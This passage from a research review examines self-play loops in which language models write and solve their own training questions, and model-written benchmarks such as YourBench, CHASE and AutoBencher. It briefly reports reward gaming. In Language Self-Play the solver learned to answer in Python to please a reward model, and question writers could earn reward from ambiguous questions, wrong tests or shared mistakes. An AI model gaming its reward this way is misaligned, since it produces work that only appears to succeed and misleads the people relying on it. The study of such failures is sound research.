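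In the second case, the solver trains on a wrong key. It earns a reward for repeating the mistake and nothing for the correct answer, so the mistake becomes more common. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that the training method makes this worse when the vote is weak. The method scales each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question, so an answer that matches the key gets a weight of √((1 − *f*)/*f*), where *f* is the share of answers that match. The weight is 0.65 when 70% match and 1.53 when only 30% do. Within R-Zero's filter, each matching answer is therefore reinforced most when the key is least reliable. The paper proposes giving no reward unless the vote is clear.

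### Harder questions and worse keys

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. In a separate analysis of four rounds, they also checked the majority-vote keys against a Gemini model's answers. The solver in the table's second column is from the end of round 1, and the last column is the current solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model is Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 before training.

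| Round | Fixed solver's score on the questions | Keys correct, by GPT-4o | Keys correct, by Gemini | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 53% | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 47% | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | not measured | 42% | 46.5 |

The solvers from rounds 2 and 3 also did 10 to 12 points worse on the third set of questions than on the first. The untrained model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the three sets, which is too irregular to show a trend in samples of this size. The questions probably became harder, but questions with no definite answer also lower these scores.

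The two estimates of key accuracy differ by up to 14 points, but both fall steadily. Wrong keys don't fully explain why the solver eventually got worse. A version with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when about 71% of its keys were correct, while the 4-billion version was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes its questions less varied and amplifies its biases.

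### Ten rounds

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, reran R-Zero for ten rounds with the same 4-billion-parameter model. The model's benchmark average peaked at 49.1 in round 3 and fell to 34.6 by round 10, below the 46.2 they measured before training.

GPT-5.6-Sol judged 200 questions from each round, and the share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed the filter in round 5 were valid, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality, reasoning that very low agreement among the solver's answers often means a question is broken. Their benchmark scores did fall when they turned the filter off, but the filter evidently let through many ambiguous questions on which the solver's answers were more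 evenly split.

To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first set, and in the second GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while trying to preserve their difficulty. The model averaged 46.5 after training on the first set and 49.9 after the second.

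The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in round 1 and 69% in round 5. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it compares wording. It split the most common type into 22 groups, so each question of that type lost only a little reward.

With Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, the model beat R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and scored 51.9 in the last. They first trained the solver to reply "invalid" to faulty questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The writer then earned a reward only for questions that the solver accepted and that a copy of the original model judged new. The share of valid questions rose from 88% to about 95%. Without the validity check, performance still collapsed in the later rounds, while removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline.

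R-Quest's loop kept improving for ten rounds with no outside answers during them, but it began with outside judgements about which questions were valid. Its validity check is also fairly crude. On held-out questions, the final solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, and its published average accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. If it mostly rejects questions it can't solve, R-Quest may be discarding valid hard questions, as CoDiQ's checker did.

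### Other rewards for difficulty

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use a simpler reward. The solver answers each question four times, and the writer gets a reward of 1 if two or three answers agree and 0 if all four agree or all differ. R-Zero's formula would give half as much reward for three matching answers as for two, so it more strongly favours questions that split the solver's answers evenly.

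The writer's arithmetic questions mostly got longer, going from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 training steps. The second expression equals about 235.69, but the published attempt rounds 384/104 down to 3 and answers 235. If the other attempts rounded the same way, 235 would become the answer key. Chen and colleagues warn that their method has no way to correct an error the model makes consistently.

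Their programming questions improved more. The writer first asked for the square of every number in a list and later for the longest stretch of a list without repeated numbers, which needs a better method. The writer also supplies five tests, each an input with its expected output, and earns its reward when the solver's program passes some but not all of them. A single wrong test can earn the full reward, because a correct program fails it and passes the other four.

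Training the writer made only a modest difference to the solver. Each score below is the average of the best results from three runs.

| Solver | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Writer never trained | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Writer trained every five steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

Chen and colleagues also had the writer produce all its arithmetic questions before training, with a prompt asking for a range from easy to hard. The questions were less varied, and the solver learned less from them. Chen and colleagues suspect that models can't reliably write difficult questions on request and do better with a numerical reward. This fits earlier experiments, in which asking models for a particular difficulty had only a weak effect.

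In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model with 3 billion parameters writes instructions and follows them. Instead of using an answer key, a separate reward model scores the responses by how much people would probably like them. The writer's reward is the negative of the average score. This reward doesn't peak at medium difficulty, so an instruction that nobody can follow well gets the highest reward.

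In some runs the exchanges became what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that didn't help. Adding a score for clear instructions and useful responses fixed this, and training could then continue indefinitely. But none of the seven criteria covers whether the task is possible. After 500 steps, a sample instruction was about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,000, one called for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, one called for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver described both tasks as extremely hard, if not impossible.

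### Keys from outside the model

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the answer key comes from running code. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output from the input, find an input that gives the output, or, in a third kind of task, reconstruct a program from examples of what it does. The system rejects programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different results when run twice.

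When the task is to find the input, the writer plants the answer and a machine does the forward calculation. The writers in The Token Games had to work without that help. Because the answer keys are correct, Zhao and colleagues can give the writer a larger reward for harder tasks. The reward is 1 minus the solve rate, so a task the solver gets right 10% of the time gets 0.9. But a task it never solves gets nothing, even though the key is correct, so the writer has no incentive to write tasks the solver can't solve.

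On tasks like those in training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving after 200 steps, while a 3-billion model levelled off. However, correct answer keys didn't guarantee better results on other kinds of task. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, all four models scored higher on mathematics when trained with R-Zero, which practises mathematics directly, than with Absolute Zero, which practises on code.

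*SAGE* rewards the writer only when it answers its own question correctly and the solver fails, so, like MathQuiz, it discourages questions the writer can't solve. *SPICE* (2025) gives the writer a document to work from, which reduces invented facts and gives the writer knowledge the solver lacks. Benchmark builders also use this advantage.

### Stalls and continued gains

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a drop in the accuracy of majority-vote answer keys from 72% to 61% over three rounds of VisPlay, which trains models on questions about images. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the variety of questions a model writes stops growing early in training, and that measures based on wording don't detect this.

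*SQL-Zero* (2026) trains models to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries. Accuracy after successive rounds of training was 57.4%, 58.0% and 58.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 43.7%, 45.3% and 44.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The model-written questions became less varied, but one run of each kind is too few to tell whether this is why accuracy stalled.

*D²Evo* (2026) reports better results over three rounds, with the model largely keeping what it learned from solving when it returned to writing. After a round of solving practice, its questions passed the quality check at least as often as after writing practice. This is some evidence that solving ability helps a model write questions. But a question can pass the check without being hard, and the model had already practised writing in earlier stages.

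### How far the writers moved

The question-writing models wrote problems closer to the limit of the solver's ability, and kept doing so as the solver improved. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time the writer supplied new questions. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that tasks drifted towards the solver's limits until both the writer and the solver struggled to respond well. These results count against imitation as a complete explanation for easy items, because a reward alone can move a model away from the difficulty it writes at by default.

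The results also support the limit set by answer keys. The writer models easily produced questions the solver couldn't answer reliably, but their keys became less accurate as the questions got harder. A training loop can reward difficulty without using an answer key, but it then also rewards ambiguity and shared mistakes.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version of R-Zero in which a single model wrote and solved the questions. This comes closest to having a model solve its own questions in a fresh context. The model's most common answer matched Gemini's on 63% of questions in round 1 and 34% in round 4. A model trained to write questions can therefore produce many that it can't answer correctly, though some of the mismatches must come from questions with no correct answer.

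Li and colleagues avoid that problem by checking the keys only on valid questions. In round 10 of their R-Zero run, the majority answer was correct on about 2% of them, compared with 55% for R-Quest. The 2% figure isn't good evidence that a healthy model writes valid problems it can't solve, because the solver had deteriorated badly by then and the scoring counted missing answers as wrong.

### Why good training questions can be bad test items

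A question that a model answers correctly half the time is good for training and, in principle, for testing. In the Rasch model, such an item gives the most information about solvers of similar ability. The two uses differ in how much they depend on the answer key.

R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model reached its best benchmark average, about 49, when only 49% of its answer keys matched Gemini's answers. In a separate comparison, the same model averaged 49.9 after training on its own questions and 50.6 after training on human-labelled ones, so its own questions were nearly as good for training. But on a test where 51% of the keys were wrong, those keys would account for more than nine in ten of the apparent failures of a 90% accurate solver.

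One reason for this tolerance is that training can improve a model's scores without teaching it any correct answers. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format, its score on linear equations rose from 44% to 55%, compared with 60% after full self-play. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a loop's questions were valid. Learning to write questions also does not necessarily make a model better at solving them, since training a model only to ask questions in ASK-E barely improved its answers.

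Training can also benefit from repetition. When Li and colleagues made R-Quest's novelty check stricter, the questions became more varied but the solver learned less, possibly because the check removed harder versions of familiar problems. A test made of many versions of a few problems, however, would measure only a few skills. *INFUSER* (2026) rewards its writer for improving the solver's results on a chosen set of problems, which the writer can do by posing easier questions that lead up to them. Those questions may be too easy to distinguish between solvers that can already handle the chosen problems.

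The models in these loops are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol to supply the correct answers, so they expected those models to be able to solve most of the questions. Questions at the edge of a 4-billion-parameter model's ability can help train that model, but they are unlikely to be useful for ranking the strongest models.

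## Giving the writer information the solver lacks

If models write easy items mainly because they have to work out the answers themselves, a model that gets its answers elsewhere should write many valid items that it can't solve in a fresh attempt. The answers can come from planted solutions or from documents, which SPICE uses during training. Benchmark builders also give the writer documents, let it build a problem in small steps, or tell it where solvers fail.

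Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025) assume in *AutoBencher* that a model without extra information can't write questions too hard for it to answer. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) argue in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* that a model can by definition solve a problem if it wrote the problem and then solved it to get the answer key. Their claim is slightly too strong, because a model can find an answer while writing and fail to find it later.

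A full test would have one model write items with and without the extra information, check every answer key independently, and then have the same model answer both sets. Several of the studies below do part of this, but none does all of it.

### Questions asked without their passage

The simplest method is to show the writer a passage and hide it from the solver. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), a later version of the paper mentioned earlier, gives an example written by Llama 3.3 70B. The model read a paragraph about France's war with Britain in North America and asked in which year French naval deployments successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg, with the years 1755 to 1758 as options. The writer only had to copy the answer, 1757, from the paragraph, while the solver has to remember it.

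*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general tool. It splits documents into short sections and gives each section to several writer models, along with a summary of the whole document. The writers must quote the words that support each answer, and a program discards questions whose quotations don't closely match the section. Another step removes near-duplicates.

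The tool wrote new versions of seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, for under $15 in total. Eight open models from 2023 and 2024 then took both the original and new versions. The table shows the scores of an older small model and the best of the eight.

| Subject | Qwen1 7B, MMLU | Qwen1 7B, new | Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 72B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 58% | 61% | 93% | 77% |
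| Social science | 80% | 46% | 91% | 52% |
| Virology | 44% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| World religions | 70% | 49% | 91% | 58% |
| International law | 68% | 69% | 91% | 90% |
| Nutrition | 63% | 71% | 91% | 88% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 68% | 81% | 83% |
| Average | 62% | 60% | 85% | 73% |

Averaged over the seven subjects, all eight models scored lower on the new questions than on MMLU and ranked in the same order. The new questions were harder, but they separated the good models less clearly. Llama 3 70B led Qwen2.5 7B by 5.8 points on MMLU and by only 0.5 on the new version.

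Social science and world religions account for about 90% of the best model's drop. In virology and anatomy, seven of the eight models did better on the new questions than on the old ones.

### Obscure facts or bad questions?

Seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the new social-science questions, though they had scored between 80% and 92% on the originals. Harder reasoning is probably not the cause, since the stronger models should then have pulled ahead. Obscure facts could be, but larger models usually remember more of them, and the new questions on international law did separate the small model from the large one. Wrong or ambiguous answer keys on a large share of the questions would better explain the similar scores, because they would limit every good model to about the same score. Determining the cause would require checking the questions themselves.

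Shashidhar and colleagues had twenty annotators check a different set of questions, 2,000 that models had written from documents published after 1 March 2025. The annotators judged about 85% of them valid. If a solver were always marked wrong on the other 15%, those questions could account for most of a strong solver's apparent failures.

The annotators also had the passage, and one of their criteria was that the passage alone determines the answer. A question can meet that criterion and still have several good answers for someone who hasn't read the passage. Among the writers, o3-mini had the highest validity, 96%, but its questions were the least varied and often routine.

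Majurski and Matuszek had people check a smaller sample. They used gpt-oss-120b to rebuild part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from open textbooks. Of the 120 questions they reviewed, 111 were well formed and had correct answers, and the textbook fully supported 104. This check also measures agreement with the source more than truth. The protective layer on stainless steel is mostly chromium oxide, but they marked an answer wrong for describing it that way because the textbook had only "an oxide layer".

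In their main experiment, Majurski and Matuszek compared model-written questions with human-written ones about the same passages, after rewording the human questions so that they made sense on their own. Solvers did slightly better on the models' questions. GPT-4.1 mini had the passages and a prompt asking for difficult questions, but its questions were so easy that every solver scored close to 100%. They were also very long, and the researchers suspect that the extra detail led solvers to the answer.

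So a writer with a passage can produce reliable answer keys and still write easy questions. The hard questions are difficult mostly because they require recalling a fact, which a solver with a search engine could often look up. Majurski and Matuszek don't consider their method ready for testing the strongest models. Neither study compares a writer's score on its own questions with its score on other questions, so they give little direct evidence about the writer's limits.

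### Building a hard problem from easy steps

In CHASE, a method from Patel and colleagues, the writer builds a problem from parts small enough to check, then hides the intermediate results, so the method doesn't need an outside source of answers. Suppose a simple problem says that Jack had 7 pens and lost 3, so he has 4. The writer continues from that answer by adding that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now. The question becomes how many pens Jill has, and the answer is 12. A further step might have Jill divide her pens equally between two boxes and add 5 to the first, which then holds 11.

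The finished problem never states the 4 or the 12, so the solver has to work through the whole chain, while the writer had to do only one step at a time. Each new step stayed only if two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, also answered it correctly. The finished problems had two to eight steps.

CHASE also produces programming tasks and questions about documents. For a programming task, the writer sees ten short functions and writes a new one that uses at least four of them. The solver gets a description of the new function, along with the needed functions scattered among 100 irrelevant ones. For a document question, the writer lists the points of the answer. It then writes long documents that contain them, along with documents that answer similar questions. The solver has to find every point and add nothing irrelevant.

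GPT-4o wrote the document questions, and GPT-4o mini wrote the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the programming tasks as well as the mathematics.

| Solver | Document questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2% | 38.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 24.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.1% | 28.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 15.6% | 53.4% |

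As a result, GPT-4o failed 45% of the finished document questions it had written, and GPT-4o mini failed about half of its own finished mathematics problems and four fifths of its programming tasks.

Some of this comes from filtering. Patel and colleagues discarded about 75% of the mathematics problems that GPT-4o mini could solve, which helped cut the set from about 1,500 to 500. Those rounded figures imply that it had solved nearly nine in ten of the original problems, so most of them were within its competence. They also discarded about half of the programming tasks it solved, cutting that set from 590 to 500. That implies it had solved only about 30% of the original tasks, so most of them were beyond it even before the filtering.

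This filter, like any that keeps the items solvers fail, also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. If 5% of the 1,500 mathematics problems had wrong keys, such problems could make up 15% of the finished test. Checking each step separately makes these errors less likely, but it can't catch a phrase that is clear in its own step and ambiguous in the full problem, such as "as many as Jack has now" after Jack's pens have changed hands twice. Patel and colleagues didn't check every item by hand, and they expect some to be ambiguous or have wrong keys.

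Most of the added difficulty seems to come from length, judging by the scores of the models that did the checking. Gemini 1.5 Flash had produced a correct program for every programming task when it saw only the functions it needed, but it succeeded only 28.6% of the time on the finished test, where those functions were mixed in with others. In mathematics, it and Llama had answered every added step correctly but solved only a little over half of the full problems. Some of these failures are due to chance or the filter. Adding more irrelevant text lowered scores further, which is an easy way to make a test harder without new ideas. Newer models handle long documents and chains of arithmetic much better, so a set built the same way would probably have to be far longer to be difficult for them.

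For comparison, Patel and colleagues also asked models directly for challenging problems and filtered out the same share of solved ones. GPT-4o scored 78% on the document questions and 89% on the mathematics, and 34 of 100 mathematics problems were flawed. The published mathematics scores are consistent with a set of 63 problems, so the flawed ones were apparently removed before scoring. Building problems in steps therefore produced harder items than asking for them directly.

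### The same kind of question with and without an article

AutoBencher gives the writer articles to write from and the results of earlier attempts. GPT-4 Turbo first proposes five topics within a subject such as economics. For each topic, it retrieves Wikipedia articles and writes about 50 questions with short answers. A weaker model answers the questions without the articles, and GPT-4 Turbo receives the weaker model's accuracy on each topic before proposing five more. After eight rounds, the program picks the topic that best combines difficulty, separation between models and unexpected rankings, and GPT-4 Turbo writes several hundred questions about it. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo writes Python code instead of retrieving articles, and the code's output becomes the answer key.

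Li and colleagues measure difficulty by the error rate of the best of 17 solvers. For economics, they also tried the method with each kind of information removed.

| What the writer had | Best solver's error rate |
|---|---|
| No articles | 0% |
| Articles, but no results from earlier topics | 21% |
| Articles and results | 32% |

When the questions were written without articles, the median model scored 95%. This comparison is the most direct evidence in these studies that a writer's questions are harder when they draw on information the solver lacks. It also comes close to testing the writer on its own questions, because one solver was a version of GPT-4 Turbo released three months after the version that wrote them. According to an appendix to *AutoBencher*, the later version did about as well as the best solver on the questions written without articles. On those written with articles, it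 scored 62% in economics, 53% in history and 50% in science.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having the key, though, because an article gives the writer both a correct answer and something unfamiliar to ask about. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions from memory, the best solver's answers matched essentially every key, so the writer evidently had little trouble supplying correct keys but wrote easy questions. Li and colleagues also noticed in early trials that the writer tended to propose well-known topics. Both observations suggest a low default difficulty, which imitation would produce, more than a limit on the keys the writer can supply.

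Wrong keys explain only a small part of the difficulty. Human checkers found errors in 3% to 7% of the answers, depending on the subject. But for the history, economics and science questions, the checkers too judged the answers against the article, and some of the published examples are hard to answer without it because they have other correct answers that don't match the key. One asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period. The key is that they had suffered a selective wave of extinction 10 million years before the main event. A solver who replied that nearly all of them died out would be right but would not match the key. Another question asks for "a byproduct" of Henry Ford's decision to raise wages, and the key is that workers could afford to become customers. Lower staff turnover would be an equally good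 answer.

Crowd workers who received the same topics and could use Wikipedia wrote easier questions than GPT-4 Turbo. The best solver's error rate on their questions was 13% in economics and 27% in both history and science, compared with 32%, 44% and 48% on the model's. The model may have been better at finding difficult facts, or it may have written more questions about details that make sense only with the article at hand.

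Extra information doesn't always help. For questions in other languages, the writer worked in English and used a translation system to convert the results. The best solver got 11% of these wrong, compared with 61% of the human-written set. The solvers could presumably translate well enough themselves, so the translation system gave the writer very little advantage.

### Telling a model where it fails

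*Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* tests a different advantage, knowledge of the solver's weak points. Fu, Heddaya and Tan had Llama 3.3 70B attempt each problem in the MATH benchmark five times and kept those it got wrong every time. GPT-4.1 mini then proposed hypotheses about which topics Llama struggled with, choosing the topics from one of five lists that ranged from broad subjects to narrow skills. A hypothesis was accurate if it predicted which of Llama's answers were right.

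For each list, the researchers took two of the most accurate hypotheses and had Llama write problems on the topics those hypotheses covered. After removing faulty problems, they selected 20 for each hypothesis. Stronger models wrote the answer keys, and people checked them. Llama then tried to solve the problems it had written.

| List of topics | Set from the more accurate hypothesis | Set from the other hypothesis |
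|---|---|---|
| Skills from an earlier study | Calculation and conversion: 90% | Coordinate geometry and graphs: 95% |
| Seven broad subjects | Geometry with algebra: 70% | Prealgebra with algebra: 90% |
| Low detail | Modular arithmetic and divisibility: 45% | Spatial reasoning: 60% |
| Medium detail | Function evaluation: 90% | Linear equations and systems: 95% |
| High detail | Function evaluation and transformations: 55% | Integer arithmetic: 95% |

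Fu and colleagues conclude that more accurate hypotheses lead to harder problems, because the set from the more accurate hypothesis was harder in all five pairs. But the two accuracies in each pair differ by less than one percentage point, and the relation doesn't hold across pairs. Llama solved 90% of the problems from an 82% accurate hypothesis about evaluating functions, but only 55% of those from a 79% accurate hypothesis about nearly the same topic. Each set also has only 20 problems, so one more mistake lowers the score by five points. Chance is unlikely to explain why the 45% set is so far below the others, but its true solve rate could easily be 30% or 60%.

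Its problems require some reasoning. One asks for the remainder when 64²⁰¹ + 37 is divided by 97 (the answer is 4), and the solution is short if you notice that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat in a cycle. Another asks how many six-digit numbers have digits that add up to a multiple of 7, which mostly takes careful counting.

Other sets are very easy, even though the prompt named a weakness and called for challenging problems. The calculation set includes a problem about sharing 48 sweets among 8 friends and three versions of a question about a bakery's daily spending on flour. The published sample of geometry problems also contains flaws, despite the checking. One problem involves cutting 25 sectors of 72 degrees from a single disc, which has room for only five, and another refers the solver back to "Problem 7". If such problems stayed in the scored sets, they caused some of Llama's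 failures. Fu and colleagues also found that Llama wrote more flawed problems when the hypothesis was more accurate.

Llama made a fresh attempt at the 200 problems it had written, graded against answer keys from elsewhere, and solved 157 in total (78.5%). Most of the problems were therefore within its competence. The prompt had asked only for problem statements, so Llama didn't have to work out an answer key. This suggests that the need to produce a key wasn't the main reason its problems were easy.

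Imitation fits the result better, since Llama was prompted to write problems similar to those in MATH and scored almost the same on them as its 77% on MATH. GPT-4 Turbo's questions became much harder when it wrote them from articles containing unfamiliar material, whereas Llama received only a topic name and mostly wrote familiar kinds of problems.
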